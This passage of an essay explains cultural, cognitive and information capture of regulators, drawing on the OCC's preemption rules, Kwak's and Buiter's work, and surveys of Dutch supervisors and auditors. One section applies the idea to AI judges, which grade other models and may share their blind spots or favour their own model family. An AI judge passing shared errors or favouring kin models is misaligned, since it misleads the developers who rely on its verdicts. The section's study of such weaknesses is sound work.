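# Cultural and cognitive capture: how overseers come to think like those they oversee

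## What cultural capture means and why it is hard to prove

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body that oversees an industry comes to serve the industry instead of the public. It is usually explained by material incentives such as bribes, campaign money, a budget that depends on industry fees, or the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry. In cultural capture, the agency's staff come to judge by the industry's assumptions without any of these incentives, because they went to the same schools as the people they oversee, admire them, see them often, and learn the subject from them. Lawyers and economists developed the idea mainly to explain how bank regulators behaved before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The same concern arises with auditors, with scientists who review one another's papers, and more recently with AI systems that grade the output of other AI systems.

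### The OCC and state law

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is the US agency that charters and oversees national banks. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian with two Citibank credit cards, sued the bank over its late fees, which on one card were $15 for each month she missed the payment deadline. Smiley argued that California prohibited such fees, though South Dakota, where Citibank had its card business, allowed them. Federal law lets a national bank charge "interest" at the rate its home state permits, even to customers in stricter states, so the case depended on whether a late fee is interest.

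In March 1995, with the suit under way, the OCC proposed a regulation that defined interest to include late fees. It adopted the regulation in February 1996, after Citibank had won in California's highest court and before the US Supreme Court heard the appeal. The Comptroller, who heads the agency, also took Citibank's side before the justices, in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency*. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia filed in support of Smiley, and those of 14 states in support of the bank. In *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously deferred to the OCC. Smiley's lawyers had pointed out that the litigation seemed to have prompted the regulation, but the Court called that irrelevant. The lawyers had also found a 1964 letter in which an earlier Comptroller wrote that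 late charges were not properly interest, but the Court thought the letter too informal to count as agency policy.

Seven years later the OCC went much further. In August 2003 it proposed to free national banks from whole categories of state law on lending and deposits, at a time when states were passing laws against predatory lending (loans on abusive terms). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the roughly 2,700 comment letters in *OCC Preemption Rulemaking* (2005). It found that 83 per cent were form letters against the proposal, from estate agents and other individuals. Of the 373 individually written letters, 85 per cent opposed the proposal and 10 per cent supported it. Some writers explicitly raised the suspicion of capture, fearing that the OCC cared too much about promoting its banks to regulate them well. The agency issued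 the final rule in January 2004 with some changes but kept its core.

James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, opens *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) with these events, which he treats as parts of a long campaign to lift limits on national banks and to stop the states from imposing their own. The OCC looks like an agency doing its industry's bidding, but it had defensible reasons. It told GAO that its rules restated what courts had already decided, that lenders were finding it hard to sell loans made under a jumble of state laws, and that some lenders might leave the stricter states. It also held that the predatory lending was not happening at national banks. Kwak grants that sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules could plausibly make credit cheaper.

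The letters are not conclusive either. The number of letters is a poor measure of the public interest, and the estate agents had their own trade to protect. Their form letter was about banks entering property brokerage without a state licence. The OCC also did not give the banks everything. It declined to declare that federal rules "occupy the field" of real estate lending, as some banks had asked, and it added the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices to the rule at the urging of consumer groups. This may not show much independence, since the agency regarded the "occupy the field" label as largely immaterial.

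In GAO's account, the OCC said it needed a rule because banks were asking it so many questions, and banks also told it that state laws were damaging the market. Consumer groups wanted public hearings, but the acting Comptroller told GAO that she did not expect to hear anything there that her own outreach meetings had not already brought up. She might have said this because she had listened to everybody, or because her sense of the possible objections had narrowed without her noticing.

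The dispute continues. In May 2026, the OCC exempted national banks from state laws about interest on mortgage escrow accounts, which hold money for a borrower's property tax and insurance (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC finalizes rules citing federal preemption of state interest-on-escrow laws*, 2026). The American Bankers Association welcomed the move and warned of a "patchwork" of state requirements, much as the banks had in 2003. By August, ten states were asking a federal court to stop the rules (Finkelstein, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*, 2026). Critics accuse the agency of reviving an approach that Congress curtailed after the crisis (Sanneh, *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*, 2026). But about a week before the OCC acted, a federal appeals court had ruled that federal law does override New York's escrow statute.

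### Definitions of capture

The theory goes back to the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. (The online magazine ProMarket quotes the line in an interview with Kwak.) Stigler and the economists who followed him assumed that politicians and regulators act in their own interest, so an industry can get what it wants by offering them money, votes or jobs.

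Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 volume in which Kwak's essay appeared, use a stricter definition. As Kwak quotes them, capture is a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Proving capture in this sense requires showing a pattern that runs against the public interest and that the industry intended and brought about. The OCC's record shows a pattern, but the other points are open to dispute. Kwak notes that the OCC might have reached its view of late fees purely by reading the statute. He is more confident about other agencies. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that it looked sounder than it was, which is hard to justify under any reading of the public interest.

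At the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole gathering in August 2008, the economist Willem Buiter accused the Fed of having been too attentive to Wall Street. Buiter (2008), in *Central banks and financial crises*, called this non-material kind of capture cognitive regulatory capture. In his account, officials end up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the people they are supposed to restrain, with no buying, blackmail or bribery involved.

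Kwak's term is cultural capture. He calls it cultural because it works through unstated shared understandings, and capture because the industry gets the same result as it would by paying. He does not insist that it meets the strict definition of capture. An industry may deliberately try to make regulators identify with it, but the same influence can also sway a choice between two policies when neither is plainly better for the public. This makes his concept broader than Stigler's and much harder to test.

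Writers use the two terms loosely, but the distinction is useful. Cultural capture occurs when overseers favour those they oversee because of shared identity, social ties or the other side's status, without any material reward. Cognitive capture occurs when overseers adopt the other side's view of reality and judge by it. Cultural capture can lead to cognitive capture, but it isn't the only route. An examiner might adopt the bankers' view of risk from a textbook without feeling any affinity for bankers.

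The outlook of the overseen can reach an overseer through several channels:

- identity: the overseer counts the other side as part of the same group;
- status: the overseer defers to people who seem richer, cleverer or more prestigious;
- relationships: the overseer has to go on living and working among the people it judges;
- common training: both sides learned the subject from the same teachers and texts;
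- dependence on information: the overseer knows mostly what the other side reports.

Kwak's own list is identity, status and relationships. He also quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who points out that an agency acting in good faith may rely on information from the affected firms and be unable to review it sceptically.

### The problem of proof

Suppose a regulator approves something that banks want. She may have come to see the world as bankers do because she spends her days with them. She may have believed in free financial markets since university, before she met any bankers. Or she may have started out sceptical, heard both sides and found the banks' case better. Her decision is the same in each case, and asking her why does not help much, because she would sincerely give the same reasons.

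The consequences of the decision don't show whether the regulator was captured either. Kwak objects to inferring bad policy from the 2008 crash, because a policy's results depend partly on luck and a sensible gamble can fail. He compares this to an American football team that tries for a first down with one yard to go and doesn't make it. He does not, however, believe the crisis was a fluke. Inferring capture from bad policy is no safer. Voters elected presidents who wanted deregulation, beginning with Ronald Reagan, and those presidents appointed officials who had favoured it for years before they came to Washington. Academic finance seemed to support them too. Kwak also concedes that friendship, deference and group loyalty are permanent features of human life, so on their own they cannot explain why financial deregulation came when it did.

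Buiter ran into the same difficulty with his own example. He thought the Fed cut interest rates too eagerly whenever share prices fell, out of sympathy with Wall Street. But falling share prices make people poorer and may signal a recession, which are proper reasons for a central bank to cut. He acknowledged that this was an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several causes equally well. He replied that the cuts were larger than those reasons could justify, but that depends on a judgement about how large they should have been.

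Kwak wrote in the 2014 essay that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) is blunter: "I completely concede the identification problem." He said that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, and that nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

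Kwak then gave an example he considered clear. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, had argued over whom to pursue for a mortgage deal that Goldman Sachs had sold. One of the agency's lawyers, James Kidney, wanted to go after senior executives and warned colleagues in an email against adopting the thinking of the people who put such deals together. The head of the team wrote in another email about "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak reads this as sympathy with defendants who seemed to belong to the same class as the lawyers investigating them. The email is decent evidence that the sympathy existed, and such evidence is rare because officials don't often write these things down. But it doesn't show whether the executives would have faced charges without that sympathy. Kwak allows that the SEC might have lost the broader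 case in court, and that he cannot judge whether it would have.

Nobody can observe cultural capture directly, but Kwak argues that it still deserves attention because a government that guards only against material self-interest leaves all other routes of influence open, and well-funded lobbies will surely use them. This is a fair reason to look for cultural capture, but it doesn't add to the evidence that it exists.

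### What would count as evidence

A single decision is not enough to distinguish a captured regulator from an honest believer. Many decisions might be, if they vary with the regulator's closeness to the regulated party, or with that party's status, when the merits are the same. Suppose a hundred bank examiners review the same loan file, and some have worked beside the bank's staff for years while others have never met them. If the first group passes the loan more often, something other than the merits is affecting their decisions. To test the status channel, half the copies could carry a famous bank's name and the other half an obscure bank's name, to see whether examiners scrutinize the famous bank less.

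Real data are rarely this clean. People who already like bankers may seek out jobs near them, in which case their outlook explains the closeness rather than the other way round. Examiners close to the bankers may also know more and be right to pass the loan, so it helps to check later who was wrong. Closeness usually brings job prospects too, and Kwak admits that the pull of relationships is hard to separate from the pull of a future salary. If every examiner had the same training, all hundred might make the same mistake, and comparing them would show no difference. That kind of capture shows up only against an outside standard, such as how the loans turned out or how people with different training judged them.

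The difficulty of proving capture also depends on which part of the overseer's job one studies. Regulation means writing rules, while supervision means watching individual firms through examinations, monitoring and enforcement. The OCC does both. Rules are public, but they are few and each raises a somewhat different question, so there is little to compare a case like *Smiley* with. Supervisors make many similar judgements about similar firms, which are much easier to compare, but most of those judgements are confidential.

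### AI judges

The problem has recently appeared in AI judges, which have no salary, school or social circle. An AI judge is a language model that people use to score or compare the outputs of other models. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next fragment of a text is, and it writes by choosing one fragment after another. To use one as a judge, a developer gives it a question and one or two answers, and tells it to mark the answer or pick the better of the two. Developers do this because human graders are slow and expensive. They use the verdicts to rank models, find faults before release and train further models.

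Training usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts its internal numbers (often billions of them) so that it predicts each next fragment a little better. The model picks up facts, styles and common errors from this text. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of sample answers written by people or other models, and often on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the preferred one. The model's answers then become more like the preferred ones.

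An AI model that judges another model's output has often had much of the same training. Different companies draw on much the same web text. A single company may reuse its data and methods across a family of models, or fine-tune a new model on an older one's answers, and sometimes a developer has a model grade its own output. If a mistaken belief is widespread on the web, both models may have learned it, and the judge will then mark the mistake as correct. The judge has taken no bribe and has no career to protect, so material incentives don't explain the error.

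With AI judges, researchers can also run the experiment that Kwak thought impractical for regulatory policy. They can give one answer to fifty judges, hide or swap its author's name, and repeat the test the next day at little cost. But a judge may favour answers from its own model family because those answers are better. To find out, researchers need a measure of quality that does not depend on either model, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution.

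## Theory: how a shared outlook weakens review, and what expertise is worth

In the older theory of capture, a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little to lose, so it wins more often. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this with newer accounts of cultural and cognitive capture, in which an industry can "somehow convince regulators to think like it". Kwak tries to explain how this happens through group identity, status and relationships, which psychologists and economists had already studied elsewhere.

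### Group identity

Psychologists have often sorted strangers into groups at random or by some trivial preference to see how they treat one another. In one such experiment that Kwak describes, players gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. In another, players trusted members of their own group more. Trainee officers in the Swiss army were also more trusting and more trustworthy towards their own platoon. The army had formed the platoons at random, so the officers can't have favoured their comrades merely because they were already alike.

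Social identity theory, associated with the psychologist Henri Tajfel, offers an explanation. Tajfel defined social identity as the part of a person's self-concept that comes from knowing they belong to a group, together with the value and emotion they attach to belonging. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, apply the theory to financial supervisors. They argue that people who count a group as part of themselves start to behave like a typical member, even where the group's norms conflict with their own. Everybody belongs to several groups, and their behaviour depends on which is most prominent at the time. A supervisor might feel like a civil servant in her office and like a former banker in a meeting with a bank's treasurer.

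Kwak uses the late fees in the *Smiley* case to show how identity could affect policy. In this example, two officials both want ordinary people to be better off, but one sees herself as a steward of efficient markets and the other as a defender of the little guy against big companies. If both hear that treating late fees as interest will make credit cheaper, the steward will be more open to the argument because accepting it fits her idea of who she is, even if she feels no warmth towards Citibank.

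Kwak thinks this channel mostly favoured the banks in finance. Until Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, no federal agency's main job was to protect consumers of financial products, so people rarely became bank regulators for that reason. People also often moved between regulating and lobbying; 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Kwak tells of a visit by the new bureau's staff to a large financial company, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who was an official from the company's existing regulator. The story is second-hand and the people in it are unnamed, but it illustrates his point.

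### Status

People sensibly defer to doctors about medicine, but they also defer to high-status people on matters unrelated to the source of their status. Kwak cites an experiment in which researchers gave players a trivia quiz and then called some of them "stars". The players believed the choice depended on the quiz, though it was effectively random. They then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Stars received better offers. Kwak admits that players may have thought people who did well on the quiz deserved more or were more likely to refuse a low offer. But in other experiments, high-status players did better in a market even when everyone could see that the status was assigned at random.

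People also copy those above them. In an experiment on charitable giving, low-status players tended to follow high-status players who gave first, while high-status players followed low-status ones less often. Imitation matters most where people find it hard to learn for themselves, which is often true of finance. In the 1990s, regulators had to decide whether banks could set their capital (the cushion that absorbs losses) using value-at-risk models, which estimate statistically how much a bank might lose. The old rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The new models had been little tested in practice, but famous economists supported them. An official who couldn't follow the mathematics might reasonably have relied on the economists' reputation. Kwak adds that holding the most advanced view also carried some prestige.

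Banking also drew status from its high pay, which officials in Washington and New York could see, and from films and novels that had made the work glamorous. At one point, financial firms were hiring 40 per cent of the Princeton graduates who went straight into jobs.

### Relationships

People care what others think of them, especially those they will meet again. Kwak cites a study in which supermarket cashiers worked faster when fast colleagues were behind them and could watch them. The effect disappeared when the cashiers shared few shifts. Regulators are in a similar position with the firms they deal with every week. The economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine, whom Veltrop and de Haan quote, compare regulators to referees, who tend to favour the home team. The financial industry is the home crowd here, because its people are the ones who will object to an unwelcome decision.

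This pressure could in principle work for either side, since consumer groups can also see what an agency does and get to know its staff. Kwak thinks it usually favours industry because officials and bankers move in the same circles, and because public-interest groups can't afford to stay involved once news coverage fades. In early 2011, while agencies were writing the rules for the post-crisis reforms, Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, spoke of 475 meetings over five months and thought more than 90 per cent were probably with large institutions or corporations.

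The experiments show that all three tendencies exist, but not how strong they are inside an agency. The players were mostly dividing small sums of money, with no duty to be impartial and no court to review their choices. Kwak relies mainly on argument and anecdote to apply the laboratory results to agencies, though researchers have since surveyed bank supervisors and auditors about their loyalties.

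### How a small bias adds up

These influences matter most in hard cases. An official may have to weigh faster economic growth against fewer personal bankruptcies, with no common scale for the two and no clear evidence about either. Kwak argues that officials then fall back on proxies, such as how much they trust the person making the argument or where that person studied. The three channels determine which side benefits from these proxies.

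The effect can be large in total without being visible in any one decision. Suppose an official decides thirty evenly balanced questions over several years, and her sympathies raise the chance of her siding with the industry from 50 to 60 per cent. The industry can then expect to win eighteen instead of fifteen. Every decision is defensible, and an unbiased official would have almost a one-in-five chance of siding with the industry at least eighteen times.

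An official who favours a firm for money would do the same for a rival who paid more. Kwak thinks that beliefs picked up through identity or status are harder to change, because the person holding them can't easily tell where they came from. Such beliefs can also make self-interest more comfortable. An official who hopes for a job at a bank but believes that banks harm consumers will feel some strain when she sides with them. The strain goes away if she comes to believe that free markets help everybody.

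### Common training and information capture

An overseer can share the mistakes of the people she oversees without particularly liking them. Suppose a bank's analyst estimates the risk of a set of mortgages from ten years of data in which house prices never fell, so the estimate is too low. An examiner who learned the same method checks the data and the arithmetic, finds both correct and approves the estimate. A more hostile examiner with the same training would probably have approved it too. The legal scholar Lawrence Baxter, whom Kwak cites, describes a bias in which people do not even perceive different views, let alone analyse them. He also traces the language of regulation to the common background and education of the powerful people who shape it.

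Dependence on information can weaken review even when the overseer doesn't share the industry's outlook. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes how this happens in US rulemaking. The law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives, and a firm that thinks the agency has overlooked something can sue. Nothing limits how much anyone may submit, whereas appeal courts limit the length of briefs. A firm with lawyers and engineers can therefore send letters, data and technical objections at every stage. Public-interest groups run out of money or expertise and drop out, leaving the agency's staff to answer one side. Wagner calls this information capture, and argues that it can happen to officials determined to resist it, and even when the firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

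Her main example is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a useful comparison with the bank regulators. Kwak notes that people often cite it as uncaptured, partly because its recruits tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. Yet in a preliminary study of its rules on hazardous air pollutants, Wagner and two colleagues found that industry sent more than 76 per cent of the comments and took part in every rulemaking. Public-interest representatives, a category that included state and local regulators, sent about 5 per cent of the comments and took part in fewer than half of the rulemakings. On average, the EPA made more than ten changes that weakened a rule and two that strengthened it between the proposed and final versions.

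These counts don't prove that industry got rules it should not have had. Some of the weakening changes may have corrected mistakes that only the firms could see, and the count weights trivial and important changes equally. But the study suggests that recruiting committed staff isn't enough to give both sides equal influence. Firms can also start trying to influence a rule well before the public comments. One corporate official told the political scientist Cary Coglianese that he had led a nine-month effort to write a 300-page document, including a draft regulation, and had given it to the agency before its own process really began. He thought it had a "tremendous impact".

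### Where cultural capture should be strongest

Kwak lists the conditions under which he expects cultural capture to matter most:

- the regulators and the industry's representatives are very similar people;
- the industry has a social purpose that regulators can identify with, such as helping families to buy homes;
- it has high social, cultural or intellectual status;
- the two sides have many social connections;
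- the issues are technically complex, and it is unclear who would gain from each policy.

He adds that it probably matters more where bribery is illegal or risky, since a bribe is the surest way to get a favourable decision.

The list also suggests why friendship and deference, though permanent habits, might have helped banks more in the decades before 2008 than earlier. Kwak thinks the conditions had become stronger. Finance had grown more complicated, existing law gave little guidance on new products, bankers' pay had risen far above officials', and lobbying budgets had grown.

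Veltrop and de Haan say that finance meets all of the conditions, but this is weak evidence that the conditions are right. Kwak was trying to explain financial regulation, so it would be odd if finance didn't fit. A better test would compare several industries and check whether regulators are more lenient in those that meet more of the conditions.

### Expertise against independence

Overseers who have nothing in common with the industry may not understand it, which is a drawback of appointing them to avoid a shared outlook. About half of the supervisors at the Dutch authorities come from the financial industry, according to Veltrop and de Haan, because the authorities need people who can assess complicated new products.

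Suppose that a share s of the errors in a bank's risk report lie in a blind spot that the bank shares with anyone trained as its staff were. An expert with that training catches 80 per cent of the errors outside the blind spot and none inside it. An outsider catches 50 per cent of the errors both inside and outside it. These figures are invented for illustration.

The expert then catches 0.8 × (1 − s) of all the errors. She matches the outsider when 0.8 × (1 − s) = 0.5, or s = 0.375. So if the bank could hire only one reviewer, it should choose the expert unless more than 37.5 per cent of the errors are in the blind spot.

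With two reviewers, an error gets through only if both miss it. Take s = 0.375 again:

- **Two experts.** Outside the blind spot, each misses 20 per cent of the errors, so both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent and together they catch 96 per cent. Inside it they catch nothing. The total is 0.96 × 0.625 = 60 per cent.
- **An expert and an outsider.** Outside the blind spot, both miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent, so they catch 90 per cent, which is 0.9 × 0.625 = 56.25 per cent of all errors. Inside it the outsider catches half, which adds 0.5 × 0.375 = 18.75 per cent. The total is 75 per cent.

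The table gives the percentage of all errors caught for several sizes of blind spot.

| Share of errors in the blind spot | One expert | One outsider | Two experts | Expert and outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 50 | 96 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 50 | 86.4 | 86 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 50 | 72 | 80 |
| 0.375 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 75 |

The two pairs do about equally well when the share of errors in the blind spot, s, is about 0.107. Above that, the outsider is the better second reviewer, even though she would be the worse choice on her own until s reaches 0.375. Adding more experts doesn't solve the problem. At s = 0.375, even a hundred of them could catch no more than 62.5 per cent of the errors. They would also agree with one another about everything in the blind spot, which someone might take as a sign that the report was sound.

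The calculation assumes that, outside the blind spot, the two reviewers catch errors independently. This probably overstates what both pairs catch, because some errors are easy and everyone finds them. In the worst case, a second expert finds only the errors the first found, and an outsider adds only errors in the blind spot. At s = 0.375 the mixed pair would then catch 0.5 + 0.1875, or about 69 per cent, which is still more than the 60 per cent for two experts under the independence assumption.

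It also assumes that the outsider catches errors as well inside the blind spot as outside it, which may be wrong if the errors there are subtle. But at s = 0.375, she needs to catch only 10 per cent of the blind-spot errors for the mixed pair to match two experts, since 0.5625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, which an outsider is likely to raise more often, and it treats all errors as equally serious. It also assumes that somebody acts on every error a reviewer finds. People who defer to status may ignore the outsider's objection because the expert sees no problem. Nobody knows the true share for bank supervision. Researchers have measured related quantities in other fields, such as how much expertise helps scientific reviewers and how often AI models make the same mistakes.

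### The case for closeness

Some theorists think closeness can improve review, partly because the people being overseen know things the overseer needs. An EPA official told Coglianese that the agency brought firms in early because otherwise it would write ridiculous rules from textbooks: "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Kwak acknowledges the point and cites work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which an agency's ability to learn from a firm's behaviour can depend on how close their preferences are. A firm has good reason to reveal little if it expects the agency to use everything against it.

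*Regulatory capture and quality* (2016) presents a formal model in which an industry can take costly actions that move an official's preferences towards its own. Some of these actions only win the official over, while others also produce information that improves policy. The chance of winning the official over can lead the industry to produce more information than it otherwise would, so an official whom nobody could influence might have less information.

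The model depends on industry providing information that reduces uncertainty, but the material Wagner describes often makes a rule harder to understand. The legal scholar Laurence Tai had proposed involving industry throughout rulemaking. In her reply, Wagner accepted that firms have a great deal of valuable information they could easily produce, but she doubted that getting it out of them would be as simple as he implied.

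The revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it oversees, may have benefits as well as the familiar risk that an official goes easy on a bank in return for a later job there. A bank might prefer to hire someone who has shown that she knows the business. In the model in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995), an official may regulate more aggressively to show a firm how well qualified she is. The effort she puts into acquiring those qualifications may also make her better at her present job.

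Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, use "regulatory schooling" for the related idea that officials learn complicated rules and then earn more in the private sector because they know them. This predicts a different pattern of departures than the hypothesis that officials trade leniency for jobs. Under that hypothesis, fewer officials should move to banks when enforcement is strict. If banks pay for knowledge, more people should join the agencies at such times to learn the rules, and more should leave for better-paid jobs that use what they have learned.

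This is a test of broad patterns, and Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss individual officials who do trade favours. Some other evidence can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* finds that financial firms' share prices rise slightly on average when the firms announce they are hiring a former regulator, but investors might be pleased about either the expertise or the favours.

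Schooling also gives officials a reason to prefer complicated rules, because knowledge of simple ones would be worth less to a future employer. Technical complexity is one of Kwak's conditions for strong cultural capture, so the incentive that makes officials strict could also make them more dependent on the industry's way of thinking. For example, an official can strictly enforce a capital rule without asking whether the risk model behind it is sound.

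The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of when closeness is worth having. Suppose an expert has a blind spot covering 10 per cent of errors and catches 80 per cent of the rest, or 72 per cent of all errors. After spending more time with the bank's staff, she catches 90 per cent of the errors outside her blind spot, but she also shares more of their assumptions, which enlarges the blind spot. She is still a better reviewer than before as long as it stays below 20 per cent, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. She and her managers could easily notice that she was finding more errors of the familiar kind, but would find it much harder to notice that the blind spot had grown.

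## Surveys and experiments with bank supervisors and auditors

Researchers who study cultural capture among regulators outside the laboratory do not agree on what to look for. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms. It groups the mechanisms under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Identity is probably the easiest of these to ask about in a questionnaire, and two Dutch supervisory bodies let researchers do so.

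### The Dutch survey

In the Netherlands, the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), checks whether banks, insurers and pension funds are financially healthy, while the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM) supervises how firms conduct their business. Veltrop and de Haan, who both worked at DNB, sent an anonymous electronic questionnaire to all supervisors of financial firms at both bodies and analysed 254 replies. The average respondent had worked in the financial sector for 4.9 years before becoming a supervisor and had supervised it for about six.

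Veltrop and de Haan measured supervisors' social identification with the financial sector using six statements adapted from a study of graduates' attachment to their old university. On a scale from 1 to 7, supervisors rated how much they agreed, for example, that criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult or that they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. The average was 3.2, so the typical supervisor tended not to identify with the sector. The average was 4.5 for four other statements that measured professional identification, such as "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am".

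The researchers also needed a measure of how well people supervised. Confidentiality rules prevented them from linking a reply to a named person's record, so they asked each supervisor to rate their own work as their boss would rate it, using general statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The average rating was 6.1 out of 7.

Supervisors who had spent longer in finance identified with it more, with a standardized coefficient of 0.18. One standard deviation was 6.4 years for previous experience and one point for identification, so supervisors with 6.4 more years in finance scored about a fifth of a point higher on average. The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak.

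Supervisors who identified more with the sector tended to rate their own performance lower. The coefficient is −0.17 in the paper's table but .18, without the minus sign, in its text. A supervisor who scored one point higher on identification would rate their own work about 0.12 points lower.

The plain correlation between these two measures was only −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The larger figure emerges once professional identification enters the calculation. Supervisors who felt attached to the sector also tended to feel attached to their profession (a correlation of 0.40), and those attached to their profession rated their work higher (0.22). The second pattern hides the first. With two predictors, the coefficient on identification with the sector can be worked out from these three correlations:

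(−0.05 − 0.22 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) = −0.138 / 0.84 = −0.16

That is almost exactly the published value. The finding therefore compares two supervisors who care equally about being supervisors, one of whom feels closer to the banks. An agency that picked out staff only by how close they felt to the industry would not necessarily find poor self-ratings.

Sector identification also mattered less among supervisors who identified more strongly with their profession. In the fullest model, its coefficient is −0.20 for supervisors with average professional identification and rises by 0.17 with each standard deviation increase. The coefficient is therefore about −0.37 for supervisors one standard deviation below the average and about −0.03, close to zero, for those one standard deviation above it. Veltrop and de Haan take this as support for strengthening supervisors' professional identity instead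 of trying to keep them away from bankers.

The estimated effect of a career in finance on supervision is much weaker than either of the two links that produce it. Multiplying them gives 0.18 × −0.17, or −0.03, which matches the paper's own estimate. Through this route, 6.4 extra years in finance would lower a supervisor's self-rating by about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. Veltrop and de Haan find the effect statistically significant, but it is probably too small to explain much of the financial crisis. Most people rated themselves near the top of the scale, though, so the measure may be too blunt to detect a larger effect.

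### What the survey leaves open

All the answers come from one questionnaire, given once. A supervisor who is unhappy at work might rate her performance lower and also think fondly of her old bank, without either causing the other. Some people also tick high numbers whatever the statement, which may partly explain why two loyalties that the paper treats as rivals rise together.

Veltrop and de Haan can answer some of these objections. The number of years a supervisor has worked in finance is a fact, so mood shouldn't distort the answer much. A general habit of ticking high numbers can't produce the interaction with professional identification, and would if anything shrink it. They also controlled for supervisors' identification with their own agency, to allow for people who identify readily with any group.

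They also try to show that identification causes the lower ratings by using previous years in finance as an instrument, meaning something that affects performance only through identification. That assumption is hard to accept, because a former banker's knowledge of banks ought to affect performance directly. If it does, the calculation can't separate the effect of identification from the effect of expertise.

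Veltrop and de Haan also argue against rotating staff between firms because, they say, supervisors' identification with the industry doesn't depend on how long they have supervised it. In their table, however, longer-serving supervisors identified with it more, with a coefficient of 0.14, nearly as large as the one for previous years in finance. Regular contact with bankers may gradually win supervisors over, or supervisors who dislike the industry may leave sooner.

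A bigger difficulty is that capture predicts leniency, while the survey collected ratings of how well supervisors do their duties. A lenient supervisor may believe she is excellent at her job, and her boss may agree, particularly if he came from the same industry and finds her decisions sensible. If the whole department shared that outlook, the ratings would be unaffected or even higher. The survey is better evidence that careers create lasting loyalties than that those loyalties change decisions.

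### Measuring leniency directly

Later research by Veltrop and colleagues addresses the gap by measuring lenient supervision, a more relevant outcome than the first survey's. It combined an experiment with a survey of supervisors, again at two Dutch financial agencies. Supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient. Earlier experience in the sector led to leniency indirectly, by strengthening that identification, and this indirect effect was weaker among people with a strong professional identity. The first survey found the same pattern.

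The researchers say that identification "leads to" leniency, but how well an experiment supports that claim depends on what it assigns at random. If the experiment randomly selects which supervisors to remind of their ties to finance before they judge a case, a difference in their judgements is an effect of those ties. But if it randomly assigns only the cases, a third factor could explain both the identification supervisors already had and their leniency. The result also doesn't show that the lenient decisions were wrong.

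Overseers can also lean towards the people they check because they see the job as a partnership. Golka and van der Zwan (2024) surveyed and interviewed the internal supervisors of Dutch pension funds, who evaluate the governing board and hold it to account. The rules require supervisors to be independent of the board, but they often stressed collaboration with it. Golka and van der Zwan attribute this partly to the design of the role and partly to the close networks among the people who run Dutch pensions. This is evidence for the relationships channel, which can operate without any affection for an industry. The study does not show whether the supervisors who stressed collaboration missed more problems.

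### Auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors and lenders, but the company pays for the audit. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed practising auditors using the same theory of social identity. Those who identified more with a client were more willing to accept the client's preferred position. More experienced auditors, and those who identified more with their profession, were less willing. Willingness to give way is a much closer measure of leniency than a general self-rating. Professional identification also works in the same direction in both occupations, which is encouraging. Fees complicate the findings, though, because an auditor may feel attached to a client whose fees she doesn't want to lose.

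Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, studied a similar problem in the laboratory by asking volunteers to read about a company for sale and estimate its value, some acting for the seller and others for the buyer. Those acting for the seller gave higher values. The gap remained when the researchers asked for private estimates and rewarded accuracy, which suggests that the volunteers believed their own biased figures.

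The experiment is useful because surveys can rarely distinguish a sincere bias from a convenient one. The volunteers had a reason to be accurate, yet they still took on the outlook of their assigned side, which they had known for only a few minutes.

### Reminding bankers that they are bankers

Social identity theory implies that reminding people of one of their identities can change how they behave. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested this on bankers.

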